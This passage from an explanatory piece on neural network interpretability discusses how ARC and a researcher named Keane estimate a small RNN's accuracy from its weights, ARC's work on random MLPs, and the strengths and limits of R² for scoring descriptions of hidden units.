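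To give the right answer, the network must also represent whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. According to Keane, a small shift of the hidden state, about a quarter of the magnitude of the main spiral, encodes this order. If variance is roughly proportional to squared magnitude, the shift accounts for roughly 6% of the total. A description of the spiral alone could thus have an R² above 0.9 and still fail to distinguish the largest number from the second-largest, much like the approximation that captured only $c$.

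ARC asked Keane whether he could turn his argument into an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He answered that he was getting close. He works out which ReLUs are active at each step. Given that pattern, every step is linear, so he can multiply the steps into a single matrix. He needs a different matrix for each pair of positions of the two numbers, 90 in all. For sequences in which the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variance of the output scores. In the opposite order, a single direction accounts for 87–93%.

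These figures are again shares of variance, and they describe sequences with only two nonzero inputs, on which the network makes no mistakes. The 4.7% of errors arise when the other eight inputs are present, so an estimate of the accuracy has to include those inputs.

ARC has since made progress on feedforward networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates their average output by passing an approximate distribution of activations through the layers. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matches the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it relies on the weights being random, and it does not track the complicated dependencies between units that training can make important. ARC also considers it an open problem to match sampling when random networks are as deep as they are wide, which matters here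 because an unrolled RNN has a layer for every step. This work does not yet yield an estimate for the 432-parameter network.

### The case for R²

By ARC's standard, nobody fully understands a network with 16 hidden units, so the standard doesn't help much in deciding which of 500 units to examine first. One pass over a text gives R² for all 500, while testing them all by replacement on ten sets of lags takes 5,000 separate runs.

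R² scores can also be compared across units and layers, since a score of 0.8 always means that 80% of the unit's variance is explained. The change in loss depends on everything that comes after the unit, so a poor description can score better than a good one if its unit is less important.

R² is also a good way to refute a description. Suppose someone claims that a unit holds the largest input so far minus the current input. One can calculate this quantity for new sequences, allow for the unit's arbitrary scale, and compare it with the activations. If the held-out R² is 0.3, the description is wrong, even if replacing the unit leaves the loss unchanged. Scoring subsets separately also shows where a description fails, as the values near 0.95 did for the reader's fit.

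The problem of cancelling residuals also has a partial remedy that needs no further runs of the network. Besides scoring each unit, one can apply the output weights to both the activations and their approximations, and compute R² for the results. This would have revealed the problem in the two-unit example. It does not measure effects on later steps, which requires feeding the approximation back into the recurrence.
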